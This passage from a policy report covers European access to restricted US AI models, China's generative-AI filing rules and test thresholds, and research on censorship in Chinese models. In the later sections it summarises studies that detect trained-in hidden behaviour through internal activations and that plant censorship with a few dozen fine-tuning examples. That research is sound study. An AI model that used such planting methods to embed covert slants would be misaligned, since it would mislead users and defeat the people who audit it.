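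A rule about ownership is much easier to enforce than one about nationality. Anthropic can check who owns a business when it signs a contract, and the answer doesn't depend on who is using the model. The rule can still fail if a customer lies or resells its access.

### Security and dependence

The best argument for holding a model back is that defenders need a head start. If everyone gets a powerful tool for finding software flaws on the same day, attackers can use it before anyone has made repairs. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, describes Glasswing as a possible template for responsible release, in which developers share dangerous abilities with defenders before attackers have them. This argument supports a short list of careful users, but they need not be American. If the aim is to repair software everywhere, an all-American list leaves some of the work undone.

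Europeans benefit somewhat from the American head start, because when Apple or Amazon repairs its software, customers in Europe get the repair too. But nobody on the list will inspect the ageing systems that run a particular Belgian bank. For this reason, Paul Timmers, a former Commission official whom Schaefer interviewed, worries about a chain of failures across Europe's financial sector.

Developers may also choose testers by competence. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested in May that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, partly to reduce the risk of leaks. He said that the British institute had a proven record and called the EU's AI Office an unknown quantity. This plausibly explains why the British had access in the spring and the EU did not, but it cannot explain why the British lost access in September.

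The European objection is mainly about who controls access. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe cannot call itself autonomous if Washington chooses which models it may see. Her colleague Sandro Gozi concluded that Europe must not depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. Events after May strengthened their argument. Within five months, American officials cut off all foreigners, readmitted them, held new models back from a close ally and then changed their minds, each time without asking the governments concerned.

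Some European officials thought the alarm was excessive. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament in May that companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models and that this was not "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted governments to get on with ordinary security work, according to LaCasse. Only 21 of the 27 member states had written the EU's main cybersecurity directive into national law.

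Europe has responded by looking for substitutes and preparing its own testers. The Next Web reports that the French bank BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral have started work on an alternative to Mythos. But Mistral is far behind the American companies, and companies outside the Union develop most of the strongest capabilities, according to an EU action plan on cybersecurity published by the Council of the EU.

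The European Commission is also working with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models and plans an EU evaluation centre that should open in 2027. The centre might address Law's complaint about competence, but it would not help if Commerce brought back the licence requirement, because a developer could then face a European demand for a model and an American ban on handing it over.

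## How China's content rules change what a model says

China's main AI rules govern what models offered to its public may generate. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require such services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. Among other things, a service must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

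### Who has to comply

The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. They exempt services that this public cannot use, as well as organisations that only develop the technology or use it themselves. The Measures therefore set no political limits on a model that a university trains for research. They also do not cover a service offered only in Hong Kong.

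Developers don't have to use the exemption. A developer that finds a second version too expensive may offer foreign users the version it made for mainland China. Bradford's theory explains the spread of EU rules by the same reasoning.

China's internet regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against services that reach the mainland from abroad and break the rules. In practice, this means blocking them. Blocking makes little difference to OpenAI's and Anthropic's official sales in China because both companies already refuse to serve the country.

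### From the company's own tests to the public list

A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the mainland public goes through five steps:

1. It decides whether the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase, but a chatbot that can discuss the news would probably qualify.
2. If the service qualifies, the company carries out a security assessment, which includes putting prepared questions to the model and counting the unacceptable answers. It also files its algorithm under separate rules that took effect in March 2022.
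3. It applies through its local cyberspace office. A new model needs a "filing" with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. An app that only calls a model with a completed filing needs a simpler "registration" with the local office.
4. Once the service is running, the company must show users which model it uses, with the filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on the product page.
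5. The company keeps its tests up to date and assesses the model again after each important update. Inspectors can ask it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in ten months, so more companies are building on models that other companies have already filed.

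In practice the filing works more like a licence than the notification its name suggests, because companies wait for the regulator to complete it before they launch. The press usually calls it an approval.

### The test numbers

The Measures set out principles but no pass marks. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, first set those in its technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration, so a company that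 ignored the standard would put its application at risk.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- eight types of content that violate the core socialist values, including subversion and separatism but also terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information;
- nine types of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy;
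- two failures that matter in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance, namely inaccurate answers and useless ones.

To check for these risks, a company builds three sets of questions, updates each at least once a month, and tests the model on samples from them.

| What the test measures | Smallest question set | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
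| Refusal of questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples allowed. Human reviewers find one of the risks in 70 of its 1,000 answers, so 93% are acceptable and the chatbot passes. The software check gives a similar result. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it must refuse, or 96%, and passes again. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it must answer, or 7%. The limit is 5%, or 15 questions, so it fails.

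The company then retrains the model to refuse less often. It now refuses only 14 of the legitimate questions, but it also answers five more of the forbidden ones, so it refuses 283 of those 300, or 94.3%, just below the pass mark. The company has to teach the model to distinguish the two kinds of question more precisely, because making it stricter or more lenient overall only makes it fail one test instead of the other.

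The questions a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. If one of these questions is about the history of the Communist Party, a refusal counts against the model, and an answer that harms the national image would count against it in the test for risks. The rules therefore push developers to shape what the model says about politics as well as what it declines to discuss.

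A weakness of the scores is that each company writes its own questions. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each type of risk but not their difficulty, so two models with the same score may have taken very different tests. Regulators and outside assessors can use the same methods with their own questions, which gives a company some reason not to make its own too easy.

### From training data to the finished answer

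Developers can apply the rules at several stages, and the national standard includes requirements for most of them. The first stage is choosing training data. Before collecting text from a source such as a website, the developer checks a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must not use the source. The developer checks the data again after collecting it. Because the limit applies to whole sources, a developer that rejects a site where 6% of the pages break the rules also loses the other 94%. A foreign news site that often criticises the Chinese government could easily exceed the limit, and the model would then not be trained on the site's sports reports and recipes either.

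The developer filters the remaining data using keywords, classifiers and human reviewers. At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must then pass human review, and 98% of a larger sample must pass a software check. If the developer uses foreign data, it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

At the next stage, fine-tuning, the standard requires the developer to check a sample of each batch of ordinary training examples, but at least one reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. Fine-tuning is also a remedy under the Measures, which require a provider that finds illegal content in its service to remove it and correct the model through further training.

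A developer could not easily skip these two stages and rely on a filter, because the 90% pass mark applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A model that freely criticises the party would fail even if a filter caught every such answer. At least some of the political control is therefore in the model's parameters, and remains there if someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

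A model that barely passes still gives an unacceptable answer to one test question in ten, so developers also add filters. The standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. Each of the eight risks concerning core socialist values needs at least 200 keywords, and each type of discrimination at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, and the company can choose how to distribute the rest. Weekly updates help because people invent new nicknames and spellings to get around the list, and because a news event can make a harmless phrase sensitive overnight.

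Keyword lists are fast and take little compute, but they cannot distinguish a historian's question from a slogan. Classifiers handle context better, and under the standard they should cover all 31 risks. Services must use both to check what users type. They must also announce a rule that temporarily suspends users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. A mainland user can therefore lose access because of the questions they ask, even if the model answers none of them.

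The last stage is the answer itself. The Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, and to remove it. Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model writes it, so a classifier that reads the growing text may recognise a problem only after the first few sentences are on the screen. The app then has to delete them. This is probably why DeepSeek's app erased half-written answers in early 2025. A service could avoid this by holding each answer until the check is complete, but users would wait longer for every reply.

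### Rules that have little to do with politics

Much of the standard would look familiar to regulators elsewhere. It requires at least 50 test questions for each type of content, so a company needs at least 450 on discrimination and 400 on the core socialist values. The forms of discrimination include ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health. The Measures also require developers to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data.

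The privacy rules are strict on paper. Before a developer trains a model on people's personal information, it needs their consent or another ground in Chinese law, and it needs separate consent for sensitive information. If it trains on what users type, it must let them opt out in four clicks or fewer. An assessor draws at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and the developer fails if even one contains personal information without a legal basis. Models learn from web text, which is full of names, so few developers could pass unless the regulator interprets the other legal grounds generously. CSET, an American research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

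A service must either keep minors out or let guardians limit their use, for example by capping their time. It must not sell minors services unsuited to their age, and it must prominently show them content that is good for their health. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, describes other laws that require recommendation services to offer a mode for minors with limits on content and time. It also describes 2026 measures on chatbots that imitate human companions. The Cyberspace Administration completed the filing of one such service in September or October.

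None of the 31 risks explicitly mentions help with building weapons or hacking computers. Some of that help would presumably count as endangering national security or as content that other laws prohibit, but the standard does not require separate questions about it. A company could therefore meet the minimum numbers of questions without testing whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

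### Foreign products with Chinese models

Foreign companies often meet these rules by using a Chinese model in China. When Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, it used Google's Gemini for several AI features in most countries and Baidu's Ernie in China. BMW announced in March 2025 that it would use Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant for cars it builds in China.

A foreign company avoids much of the work by using a Chinese model, because the developer has already filtered the data, trained the model and passed the tests. A carmaker whose assistant only calls that model through an API needs the local registration, not the national filing.

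Apple had a harder task because its AI features run partly on the phone. They briefly appeared in mainland China in March 2026. City News Service reported that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought this was probably an accident, partly because the system seemed to use Google's image search, which China blocks.

On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published a list of seven smartphone AI services that had completed the filing. They belonged to Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that this was the first time the agency had cleared models made specifically for phones. Apple completed this step at the same time as its Chinese competitors, but the companies may have applied at different times, so this does not show that the regulator treated them alike.

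Apple also needed permission from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) cites an October report that the ministry had issued permits for adding two Alibaba models to iPhones, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang. On 31 October Apple and Alibaba announced a public release of the features in December. Developers could test them from 4 November.

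In the Chinese version, Qwen does what ChatGPT does in other countries, answering questions that Siri passes on and writing text on request. According to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), users choose whether to turn Qwen on, and the phone asks them before sending it a question, document or image. Alibaba says it will not train its models on these exchanges. Apple's own service handles the other features, including summaries of notifications and emails, live translation, proofreading and removing objects from photos.

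It is less clear whose model runs on the phone. China Daily says the July filing is for Apple's own on-device service, but Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) quotes an academic who regards the Chinese model as the backbone of the whole system. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026), Baidu told the South China Morning Post in July that it was also developing features with Apple. Its role in the finished product is still uncertain.

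The phone also carries a filter. The national standard requires any AI service that runs on a device to check its output against a keyword list, keep logs and update the list whenever the device is online. TechNode reports that code in a test version of Apple's software described a "security mechanism", supplied by an unnamed Chinese company, that the phone downloads and updates automatically. Users' requests would stay on the phone rather than go to Apple or that company. This is compatible with the standard, which lets a company offer a way to export the logs on the device instead of uploading them.

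A filter of this kind can apply to private messages. If someone in Shanghai asked their phone to summarise an email that mentions a banned subject, the filter would have to check the summary because it is generated content, and the user might get no summary at all. It is not yet known how Apple's filter treats such cases.

As of 2 December Apple had not released the features to the public, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). If Apple keeps to its schedule, Chinese iPhone owners will get them about 26 months after Americans did. They will still lack the image-making app Image Playground and the rebuilt Siri AI, which Europeans also lack. Only iPhones will get the features at first. The regulator had extended Apple's filing to tablets and laptops by 9 November, according to a headline linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*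 (2026), but MacDailyNews reports that Apple still needs further approvals for those devices.

The rules that Xinhua reports for who gets the Chinese version match those Apple has used to keep the features off in China, so they depend mainly on where the owner bought the phone. According to MacDailyNews, a phone sold in mainland China keeps that version, with its filter, when its owner travels abroad. A student who buys an iPhone in Beijing and moves to Toronto would therefore still have the filter. The Measures protect only the mainland public from unapproved content, so Apple seems to be going further than they require.

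## Whether Chinese censorship travels with the model abroad

Most Chinese AI reaches people abroad through a developer's website, its API, or a downloadable open-weight model, rather than through a Chinese phone. The Interim Measures would let the developer give these users a version without the political limits.

How much of the censorship reaches users abroad depends on whether it is in the model's parameters or in separate filters. A downloaded copy carries only what is in the parameters, while on an international website or API the developer can keep the mainland app's filters or drop them. No researcher appears to have put the same questions to the mainland app, the international service and the downloaded copy of one model, so comparing them requires combining several studies.

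### How Chinese models answer

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics through their APIs, usually in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

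A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Pan and Xu also counted answers that failed to convey the key facts, which made up about 22% of DeepSeek's answers and 6–10% of the American models' answers. Some disputed the question's premise. Others left out the main point, like one about internet censorship that described only lawful management of the internet. One model called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. That may have been an ordinary error by a model that had little information about him.

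Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, alongside American models. Its requests, all in English, asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. In one pair, Kimi gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

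The models were most reluctant to help people organise, even in support of the government, and refused 54% of such requests. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government but involved no organising.

Comparisons between whole groups of models are less reliable, and the result can depend on which American models are included. Liu and colleagues also compared models' responses to requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, with their responses to other harmful requests. The Chinese models' extra caution about politics could have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

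The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, measures slant instead of refusal, by calculating the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The newest DeepSeek model tested, V3.1, had a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI then expanded its questions, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that it agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Kimi and DeepSeek scores are not comparable because the questions changed.

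CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since its announcement about DeepSeek quotes the commerce secretary celebrating American dominance. But Pan and Xu, both university researchers, also found more refusals in Chinese than in English. The stated scope of CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, covers capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship.

Counting only refusals underestimates the censorship in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often avoided the task without refusing it, which they did in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting these evasions as refusals widens the gap, but it stays smaller than in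 English.

For a user abroad, the language of the question may therefore matter more than the country. Going by CAISI's figures, Kimi K2 Thinking would repeat little of the Chinese Communist Party's line to a user in Madrid who asked in Spanish, and much more to one who asked in Chinese.

### App, foreign service and download

The filters around a hosted model do reach foreigners. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to the websites of five Chinese chatbots, asking each question five times in each of three written forms (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They also read the traffic between the browser and the company's servers, which revealed blocks that the page did not explain. In one case, Qwen's servers sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping as China's leader, and then the page replaced it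 with a content warning.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 80: English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

These figures cover only the filters. If the model itself refused or gave the official line, the question counted as unblocked, so Doubao's low figures do not show that it discusses politics freely.

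The filters on questions were very consistent, and four of the services blocked the same questions on every attempt. The filters on answers were erratic. In 349 cases a service blocked its own answer to a question at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them.

The team also tested the services over public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found the same filters blocking questions there. They report no tests from inside mainland China, so their results show that the filters apply to users abroad, but not whether they are as strict as the filters for users in China. A Chinese company can censor the two groups differently. A 2016 study by Ruan and colleagues, which Ablove and colleagues cite, found that the messaging app WeChat had one censorship policy in China and another abroad.

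Companies that build on a Chinese API can run into the filters too. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API, when tested on 646 sensitive topics, sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test about Taiwan's sovereignty in which Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive questions. The researchers used the model through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models.

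Downloading a model removes these filters, but some models still censor their answers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1, using 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. For 97% of them, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused to answer the rest.

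| Model | How the researchers ran it | Censored answers to the 10,030 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open weights | All, because they chose the questions this way |
| DeepSeek V3 | Microsoft's cloud | 1,344 (13%) |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's answers | Open weights | 0.15% to 0.30% each |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Open weights | 13 clear refusals (0.1%) |

R1's score on this set was certain to be 100%, so a separate test is more informative. Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of those subjects. They also translated the original set, and R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Because they had selected the questions in English, these figures do not show that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese.

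QwQ-32B censored very little when downloaded but much more on Alibaba's own website, because Alibaba had put most of the controls in the online service. DeepSeek had built much of R1's censorship into the model's parameters, so a foreign company that downloaded R1 got that censorship too.

### Training, missing data or different sources

A Chinese model might differ from an American one simply because it was trained on different texts. Chinese state media publish a great deal, and a model trained on a lot of Chinese text will absorb some of their views even if its developer wants a neutral model. American models are trained on these texts too. According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Nature* found Chinese political media in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, though this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship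 Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere.

Developers can also remove texts from the training data, as the Chinese standard requires. A model trained this way may have no information about an event, and will then give a vague or invented answer. Any one such answer can look just like deliberate evasion.

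Pan and Xu tried to separate deliberate restriction from two other explanations, training data and weaker technology. If training data were the whole explanation, each model should behave very differently in Chinese and English. The models did differ by language, but much less than Chinese models differed from American ones. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes weaker technology an unlikely cause. ChatGLM refused the least of the Chinese models. It was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, but it also came from a university background. Pan and Xu used APIs, so they could not tell a filter from a trained refusal. They do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the difference between Chinese and American models.

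Liu and colleagues can rule out general caution because their paired requests differed only in place names. They can also rule out confusion because, when asked to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled criticism as involving no organising 95% of the time. But the researchers counted blocks by a service's filter as refusals, so their results do not show which part of the system refused.

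The best evidence of trained censorship comes from the models' internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained the raw version to match the assistant's internal activity on harmless text. The two versions then matched on other subjects but diverged sharply on sensitive Chinese politics. Meta's Llama 2 showed no such gap. The difference in Qwen therefore came from fine-tuning and not from the text the raw model was trained on, though the experiment does not show what Alibaba intended.

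R1's behaviour also suggests that fine-tuning is the cause. Naseh and colleagues had it summarise and translate articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, and it showed no sign of censorship. A model that lacked knowledge of these subjects, or that reacted to keywords, would probably have failed at these tasks too. R1 censored its answers to direct questions, as one would expect if its developer had trained it to give set replies to sensitive questions.

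Such training takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. But it also began to censor other political subjects, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

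### The versions that others retrained

Because R1's weights are public, American companies could retrain it. The best-known result is *R1 1776*, a 2025 model from Perplexity, an AI search company. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts at Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that China censors. The company then collected 40,000 prompts about them and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers.

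eWeek gives an example of the change. Asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese retaliation against Nvidia. Perplexity says the model kept its reasoning ability. When Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 questions, it censored none of them.

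Naseh and colleagues compared 600 of R1 1776's answers with the original R1's, after getting R1 to reason through the questions instead of giving its stock reply. OpenAI's o3 judged R1 more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%. The judges only chose the better of two answers, so these percentages do not measure how often either model was wrong. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

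Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, also from 2025, used over ten times as much data as R1 1776. Microsoft fine-tuned R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering subjects with reported bias, and on 110,000 examples about safety and declining requests. It used R1 itself to write the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft reports that the model answers most of the questions R1 blocked, that its reasoning is still competitive, and that it does better than R1 1776 on safety tests.

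Perplexity's published tests cover censorship, mathematics and reasoning, so they show little about how its retraining affected R1's refusals of dangerous requests. Microsoft treated those refusals as a separate problem and added training for them. A developer can therefore remove political refusals without removing safety refusals, but has to check both.

Retraining also has to be repeated for each new model, and demand for the retrained version may not last. No provider on OpenRouter has served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025.

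A distilled model can also lack the censorship of the original. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that had distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and the distilled model answered that there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. The six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 fit the same pattern. However, the Taiwan experiment suggests that a few dozen censored answers in the training examples might be enough to pass the censorship on.

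### Is one version for everyone cheaper?

No Chinese developer appears to have published what a separate foreign version would cost, so the evidence comes from what developers do. On their websites, they seem to find it easier to give everyone the same filter. A company may lose its right to operate in China if the filter is too loose, whereas a filter that is too strict annoys some foreign users. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the refusals are broad because a broad rule may be cheaper to build than one that copies the state's finer distinctions.

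For downloadable models, the cost of training is a weaker explanation. Perplexity needed only 40,000 prompts to retrain R1, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples just to produce its six small models, so DeepSeek could surely have afforded an uncensored R1 for foreigners. But it would also have had to test and maintain a second model, and might have had to explain to officials at home why that model discussed Tiananmen Square in English. The law exempts foreign services, but that may not feel like much protection to DeepSeek.

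For QwQ-32B, Alibaba published one set of weights with little censorship and put a strict filter on its own website. This was probably cheaper than either course, because it needed no second model. It would be harder with a model that Alibaba had to file in China, because the 90% pass mark applies before any filter. DeepSeek did not make a second version of R1, so Perplexity and Microsoft paid to make their own.

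## What a regional version costs

A developer that faces stricter rules in one region than elsewhere has four basic options. It can follow those rules everywhere by giving everyone the same version, as DeepSeek did with R1. It can also build a separate version for the region, stay out of it, or launch the product unchanged and risk a penalty.

### The options in numbers

The cost of each option is the profit the developer loses compared with a world without the strict rules, where it could sell its original product everywhere. Let R be the monthly profit from the strict region, W the monthly profit from the rest of the world, and T the number of months the product will be on sale. Let d be the share of profit the developer loses because some users who get the strict version use it less or leave. Building the strict behaviour costs B once, including the legal work. Confining it to one region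 costs another S once and m every month, because the developer has to separate the users and keep testing both versions. A developer that ignores the rules pays a penalty F with probability p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is $10 million, W is $40 million and T is 24 months. The strict version loses 5% of profit. Building it costs $5 million, separating it costs $6 million, and running two versions costs $500,000 a month. There is a 10% chance of an $800 million penalty.

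| Option | Cost in symbols | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version everywhere | B + d(R + W)T | $65 million |
| Regional version | B + S + mT + dRT | $35 million |
| Withholding | RT | $240 million |
| Launching unchanged | pF | $80 million |

The regional version is the cheapest option in this example. A developer that complies pays B and loses dRT in the strict region whether it ships one version or two, so those terms don't affect the choice between them. The regional version is cheaper than a single version when S + mT is less than dWT. Here S + mT is $18 million and dWT is $48 million.

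This comparison no longer depends on R. As in Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect, a large market makes a company comply with its rules, but the company's sales elsewhere then determine whether it keeps two versions. A developer that sells mainly in Europe would lose little by giving all its customers the European version, but one that sells mainly in America would lose a lot.

The next table gives the cost of each option in millions of dollars when one number is changed at a time, with the cheapest in bold.

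| Change to the example | Strict everywhere | Regional version | Withholding | Launching unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | **35** | 240 | 80 |
| The strict version loses 1% of profit instead of 5% | **17** | 25.4 | 240 | 80 |
| Two versions cost $3 million a month instead of $500,000 | **65** | 95 | 240 | 80 |
| The region earns $500,000 a month instead of $10 million | 53.6 | 23.6 | **12** | 80 |
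| The chance of a penalty is 2% instead of 10% | 65 | 35 | 240 | **16** |

Shipping one strict version is cheapest when users hardly mind it, which here means a loss below about 1.9%, or when a second version is expensive to maintain. Withholding the model is cheapest only if the region brings in about $1 million a month or less. Launching it unchanged is cheapest if the chance of a penalty is below about 4.4%. Some developers may have reasoned this way in August 2026, when about 20 models appeared to lack the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. The advantage of launching unchanged is unlikely to last, because a regulator that has warned a company is more likely to fine it and can also order the product off the market.

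The developer can also wait n months for the regulator to clarify the rules. If c is the chance that the regulator then clears the original product, waiting costs Rn + (1 − c)(B + S + (m + dR)(T − n)) on average. The first term is the profit lost during the wait, and the rest is the expected cost of still needing the regional version. With an even chance of clearance, a one-month wait costs $27 million, which is less than building at once. A two-month wait costs $36.5 million, which is slightly more.

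If the strict behaviour cost $45 million to build, perhaps because the developer had to retrain the model, the regional version would cost $75 million in total, while waiting three months would cost only $66 million. A long delay therefore suggests that the compliant version is expensive, that the region earns little, or that the company hopes to gain something the formula leaves out, such as a softer law.

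### What each kind of difference costs to make

No AI developer appears to have published the cost of a regional version, so the evidence on S and m is indirect. The cheapest difference to make is probably in the contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* is a separate agreement for European users, which takes lawyers' time to write but requires no change to the model.

A setting that customers can switch on is also cheap for the company that adds it. Microsoft lets business customers use Anthropic's models in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU*, a consultant's guide, these models are off by default for organisations in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), but an administrator can turn them on. This shifts some of the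 work to customers, who must each check whether using the models would break their own rules.

Keeping data in one region takes more engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* describes an option for API customers under which the company processes requests in Europe and doesn't store them. At launch, customers could choose it only for new projects. Schools and businesses using ChatGPT likewise had to set up new workspaces, apparently because it is easier to separate users before they have built anything.

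A regional service also needs enough servers for its own busiest hour. Suppose Europe and America each need 100 servers at their own peak, but only 40 at the other's. Two separate services need 200 servers, while a shared one needs 140. Microsoft has given up part of its regional separation to save capacity. According to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, since 17 April 2026 it has by default let servers outside the EU process European customers' Copilot requests when demand peaks. Customers can opt out, and some large businesses, schools and public bodies may have the setting off by default.

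Safeguards require specialist staff. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It also set the safeguards to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch, the kind of loss that d measures. A classifier for one country would need its own examples and its own tests for harmless requests blocked by mistake, though it could reuse much of the design.

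Separately trained models are expensive mainly because the work of maintaining them grows with the number of models. Anthropic lists nineteen Claude models that mark their output. If it trained a European version of each, it would have to test 38 models. It would also have to repeat the training for each new model it released, as with the retrained versions of R1.

Legal work, by contrast, can be largely a one-off cost. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content went through several drafts, and Google objected that many provisions in the second lacked a clear legal basis or were disproportionate or uncertain. But Google signed the final code in July 2026 (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). A large company can spread the cost of this work over many products, which a small company with a single product cannot do.

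### Who marks AI-generated text, and where

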